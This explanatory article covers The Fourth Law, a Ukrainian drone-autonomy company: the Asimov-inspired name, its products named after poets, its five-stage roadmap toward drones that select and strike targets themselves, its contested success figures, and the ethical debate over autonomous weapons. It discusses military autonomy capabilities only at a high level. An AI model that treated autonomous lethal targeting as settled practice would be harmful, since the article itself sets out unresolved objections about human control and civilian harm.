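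The companies did not publish the terms of the merger, including how much of the new company each side's owners received. Outside investors had bought into The Fourth Law, while Azhnyuk and his four partners had started Odd Systems. Azhnyuk had an interest in both companies, but the partners and the outside investors would each have wanted a higher value for their own.

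## What do the name and the stated mission mean?

The name refers to the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. In its publicity, the company hints at a fourth law without saying what it would require. Its stated mission is to make autonomy cheap enough for every FPV drone, and eventually to have drones fly whole missions without a pilot. By October 2026, the company had put the first of its five planned stages into wide use, but progress toward full autonomy was slower than Azhnyuk had forecast.

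### Asimov's laws

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. HSE, a Russian university, traces the laws to Asimov's story "Runaround", published in March 1942. Clarke, who studied them for information technologists, dates them to 1940, probably because Asimov worked them out before he stated them in print.

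In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov added a law that takes priority over these three: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing. He called it the Zeroth Law because it ranks above the First. It was the fourth he wrote, and both HSE and an encyclopedia article reposted on the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2018) call it a fourth law.

Other people have proposed their own fourth laws. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) promoted one by Dariusz Jemielniak, a faculty associate there, that would forbid a robot or AI from deceiving humans. The phrase therefore has no fixed meaning, and only the company can say what it meant by the name.

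### Which fourth law?

The closest thing to an official explanation of the name is in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, which seems to reproduce the company's July 2025 press release. It describes the name as a reference to Asimov's laws "with a hint at the discovery of an enigmatic Fourth Law". Litnarovych covered the announcement in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* and wrote of a "necessary" fourth law. Resilience Media, also covering the announcement, wrote that the company was looking for an undiscovered law by making drones more autonomous. Ukraine's Arms Monitor later described a hypothetical law that would extend the other three.

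A short Resilience Media profile from 2026 is the exception. It identifies the fourth law as one that Asimov introduced later, under which robots may do harm to save humanity. This must be the Zeroth Law, and the paraphrase is fair, since a law that outranks the First can override the ban on hurting people. This reading would suit a weapons company better than an undiscovered law does, but Asimov published the Zeroth Law in 1985, so it doesn't need to be discovered. Azhnyuk also gave Latent Space a narrower mission than saving humanity, which was to "increase defensibility of Ukraine and the free world". The profile's writer may have known Asimov's books and filled in the answer.

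No explanation of the name from Azhnyuk has been found, though he may have given one in a Ukrainian-language interview. He calls himself "a lover of sci-fi", so the name may just be a fan's way of suggesting that the old rules are incomplete.

Whichever reading is right, the company's drones do what the First Law forbids. An FPV drone that attacks soldiers follows the Second Law by obeying its pilot, and the Third Law allows it to destroy itself in the process. But the First Law also forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction, so a robot that stood by while soldiers killed civilians would break it too. This is close to Azhnyuk's argument that it would be immoral not to fight back. The First Law does not specify whom to protect when saving one person means harming another.

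*Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023) points out that Asimov's robot stories describe failures of the Three Laws, although politicians have cited the laws as a model for regulating AI. The paper calls building rules into a machine "regulation by design", and concludes from the stories that it is fallible and does not remove the need for human judgement or actual law. Naming a company after Asimov's laws is therefore not a promise that its robots are harmless.

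### From one drone to whole industries

The company's description of its work has grown more ambitious. In January 2024 Azhnyuk told AIN.UA that a fully autonomous system would do without a pilot what it already did with one, but "faster, better, and more accurately". A year later he told Stone that "inexpensive individual drone autonomy" was the most important defence technology of the decade. By July 2025 the phrase had become "massively scalable drone autonomy", according to Tech.eu.

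The new wording put more emphasis on how many drones would have the software. The company said it had designed TFL-1, its first autonomy module, so that factories could make hundreds of thousands a month. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of production, that would have been enough for most new FPV drones. Litnarovych wrote that the company could already produce this many, which was probably a misreading. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that same month that thousands of modules were at the front.

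The July announcement also included a prediction that by 2030 autonomous robots would be disrupting trillion-dollar industries, including transport, agriculture and construction as well as defence. They would deter attackers and take over jobs that people find dull or dangerous. The prediction is about robots in general, so it could come true even if The Fourth Law never sells a civilian product. All the products Azhnyuk described to Latent Space in April 2026 were for military use.

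The company expects to reach other industries by transferring its software to other machines. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the software was "easily transferable" from FPV drones to fixed-wing aircraft and even missiles. Some months later, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that TFL-1 did not yet work on fixed-wing drones because the engineers had concentrated on quadcopters, the four-propeller design used for most FPV drones. By April 2026, Azhnyuk listed fixed-wing aircraft among the platforms the company worked on. If adapting the software to another kind of drone took this much extra work, adapting it to tractors or building sites would probably take far more.

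For FPV drones the company plans five stages, which Azhnyuk modelled loosely on the levels used for self-driving cars:

1. **Terminal guidance:** the software takes over for the last 500 metres or so, as TFL-1 does.
2. **Bombing:** a person still picks the target, but the software decides when to release the bomb, and the drone can come back for another mission.
3. **Target detection and engagement:** the software finds a target and decides to attack it.
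4. **Navigation without GPS:** the drone finds its own way when satellite signals are unavailable.
5. **Take-off and landing:** the drone leaves and returns without a pilot.

The moral argument changes at the third stage, because in the first two a person chooses each target. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the third stage more bluntly as "Autonomous Search and Destroy". The last two stages are about flying, and an unarmed delivery drone would need them too. After all five, the company foresees swarms, drones that carry other drones, and fully autonomous interceptors.

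### Drones named after poets

Azhnyuk has explained the names of his products much more fully than the name of his company. The Lupynis-10 drone is named after Anatoliy Lupynis, a poet and political activist who, NPR reports, endured decades of Soviet imprisonment and psychiatric torture. The Stus-7 drone is named after the poet Vasyl Stus, who died in a Soviet labour camp in 1985, and the Kurbas thermal cameras after Les Kurbas, a theatre director whom the Soviet secret police shot in 1937. The Horska-12 interceptor is named after the artist Alla Horska, and the Khvylovy-17 radio repeater after the writer Mykola Khvylovy. The developers choose the person they associate most closely with each product, according to dev.ua's *They come back and pay off their debts*.

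Azhnyuk said in that article that Moscow wanted these people to disappear from history, and that now "they are returning and paying off their debts". He thought the metaphor appealed to soldiers and motivated engineers to join, and he found it more interesting than naming a drone after a sparrow or a swallow. According to dev.ua, he complained on another occasion that schoolboy jokes were unworthy of the Ukrainian army and offered his own product names as a better example. He had earlier been less solemn himself, introducing Odd Systems as a maker of "sports" drones.

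Azhnyuk says the products are named after people "tortured by the Moscow regime". That is true of everyone he lists except Olena Teliha, a nationalist poet whom the German occupiers killed in Kyiv in 1942. The product names are better evidence of why the company exists than the company name, which refers to Asimov and could belong to any robotics start-up. They present the war as the continuation of a much older struggle with Moscow.

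### When was full autonomy supposed to arrive?

In January 2025 Azhnyuk told Stone he was "pretty sure" the company would deliver full autonomy that year, "at least in some limited forms". He had told Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, much the same a few weeks earlier, when he presented the company's work to him and President Zelensky. In July he forecast individual demonstrations by the end of the year, which was a smaller promise because a company can demonstrate something long before it can supply it.

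It is unclear whether the company kept even the smaller promise. In 2025 it launched TFL-2, the second-stage bombing module, which Azhnyuk could call a limited form of autonomy. But a person still designates the target, and manual flying resumes after the bomb drops, so the module falls well short of the drone he had described to Stone.

The company then became more cautious. In written answers to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, probably from around the end of 2025, a representative said AI would not replace drone operators in the next two or three years but would reduce their workload. Over five to ten years, the representative said, AI "may independently perform certain standardized missions", which would mean sometime between about 2030 and 2036.

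Azhnyuk sounded more optimistic in April 2026, when he told Latent Space that full autonomy was "happening as we speak". But he also compared it to self-driving cars, which had taken many years longer than their makers promised because they had to handle so many unusual situations. He said there was a wide gap at every stage between a prototype and something ready for production in the millions. He and the representative probably differed mainly because he was talking about prototypes, while the representative was talking about what soldiers would have. The New York Times reported the same month that the company was testing drones that flew a programmed route and struck targets identified from a database. This would cover much of the third stage, though only in tests.

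The system NPR saw in October 2026 was still at the first stage. In a field outside Kyiv, a pilot with the call sign Professor flew an unarmed Lupynis towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen, a red flash showed that the software had locked on, and he let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. This was one demonstration of a product already in service, so the company may have had more advanced drones that it did not show.

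In September 2025 Azhnyuk also predicted that most frontline drones would have terminal guidance or something similar within six to nine months, or by June 2026. NPR's report that dozens of units used the Lupynis is too vague to test this prediction. The 90% crash rate that The New York Times gave in April suggests that most frontline drones lacked such guidance, unless the figure was already out of date.

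### How much does TFL-1 help?

The company says TFL-1 makes FPV missions several times more successful for a small extra cost. The size of the claimed gain varies.

| Where the claim appeared | Gain in mission success | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| dev.ua, quoting Azhnyuk in June 2025 | 2 to 3 times | 10–20% |
| Startup Reporter, July 2025 | 2 to 5 times | 10–20% |
| Resilience Media, July 2025 | more than 2 times | 10–20% |
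| Ukraine's Arms Monitor | 2 to 4 times | 10–20% |
| Resilience Media, 2026 | 2 to 4 times | 10% |

A $70 module adds 14% to the cost of a $500 drone, which is within the usual range but above the 10% given in the 2026 profile. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found the complete Lupynis-10 on Brave1's online marketplace for about $480, a price comparable to that of most similar drones without autonomy.

The gain in success depends on how often drones succeeded without the module, which Resilience Media noted in 2025 that the company did not disclose. A fivefold gain is possible only if that rate was 20% or lower. The soldier whose rate rose from 20% to 71% had a gain of about three and a half times, in the middle of the range, but a pilot who already hit half his targets could at best double his rate. It is also unclear what the company counts as success. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that a drone may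 damage a target without destroying it, or hit it and fail to explode, but he did not say how the company counts these cases.

Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, called TFL-1 "a truly effective system" after his pilots had used it for several months. His endorsement is useful evidence that TFL-1 works in combat, but it appeared in the company's own announcement and included no numbers. A gain of two to four times is plausible for pilots who face heavy jamming, though nobody outside the company seems to have measured it.

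### Objections to strikes without human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross is among the groups that oppose strikes without full human control. In 2021 it asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict where and for how long other kinds may operate. Critics worry that such weapons lack human judgement and that nobody would be accountable for their mistakes. Perišić (2025), a law professor at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, examines them in terms of the laws of war, human dignity and "meaningful human control", and notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the complaint that AI increasingly directs weapons "with minimal human oversight".

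Azhnyuk told Latent Space that he saw "no issues" with the morality of his work, but then accepted that the maker of a tool has some responsibility for its use. The head of the company's test team gave the most direct reply to the critics, telling NPR that humans select the target. This is a good answer for terminal guidance and the bombing module, but it does not apply to full autonomy, in which the software selects the target.

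Azhnyuk argues that a person still makes the decision when launching a fully autonomous drone, just as a gunner does when firing a shell. Nobody stops a shell 500 metres from its target to ask whether it should strike. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a gunner chooses where the shell will land. The operator of a fully autonomous drone is responsible for sending it to an area, but the software selects which person or vehicle there to attack, so the operator may not know whom it will kill.

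Azhnyuk's better argument is about precision. When an interviewer asked what would happen if fog confused the drone, he answered that a mortar round can land half a kilometre off target. He predicted that in five to ten years it would be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they would be more likely to hit the wrong thing. If he is right, this would justify full autonomy as well as terminal guidance. But a drone can fly precisely into someone it has wrongly identified as a soldier, which is a different problem from a mortar's inaccuracy. To settle the matter, he would need to show how often the software makes that mistake, and he gave no figures.

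The drones also have a geofence, a boundary outside which they will not strike. Azhnyuk told The New York Times that this was meant to stop a drone from attacking civilians or turning back on the soldier who launched it. A geofence could work at any stage of autonomy, and it partly meets the Red Cross's demand for limits on where these weapons operate. De Cooman and Petit call this kind of measure regulation by design. However, it cannot protect a civilian or a surrendering soldier inside the boundary. Azhnyuk acknowledged on Latent Space that there were virtually no civilians near much of the Ukrainian front, and that an operation against terrorists living among civilians would require more care. The company hopes to export its products, so this limitation will matter more if buyers use them in other kinds of war.

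Azhnyuk told NPR that AI, like fire and steel, can do good or harm, and that "it's the human that decides how to use that tool". This argument fits terminal guidance, where a human chooses the target. It is weaker for full autonomy, because critics object to handing part of the decision to the tool. He also called the drones "calculators" and said they were no more likely than a warehouse full of shells to rise up like the robots in the *Terminator* films. He may well be right, but the Red Cross is concerned that drones will carry out unlawful strikes while working as designed.

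His other defence is that Ukraine's enemies will not hold back. On Latent Space he said that someone facing a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards. This argument covers full autonomy, and later events give it some support. In August 2026 Pricop (2026), in *Peste câțiva ani, vom trăi într-un film Terminator*, reported that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three people in the Zaporizhzhia region. Tangermann (2026), in *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*, reported that Ukrainian commanders said fully autonomous Russian drones were targeting civilians. The commanders are a party to the war, but if their account is right, Russia is not waiting for an international agreement. The attacks are also what the critics fear, and they do not show that a Ukrainian drone would choose its targets any better.

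The company has been more open to regulation of military AI than its founder. When Ukraine's Arms Monitor asked whether international agreements on military AI might hold Ukraine back, the company disagreed strongly, calling them "a competitive advantage, not a constraint" because they improved testing and cooperation with partners. Azhnyuk seems to have had stricter rules in mind when he warned against too much regulation. The company can support both positions as long as the agreements set standards for testing. A ban on software that selects human targets would force it to choose between them, because its third stage depends on target-selection software and the image-recognition system already in its drones can look for enemy soldiers.
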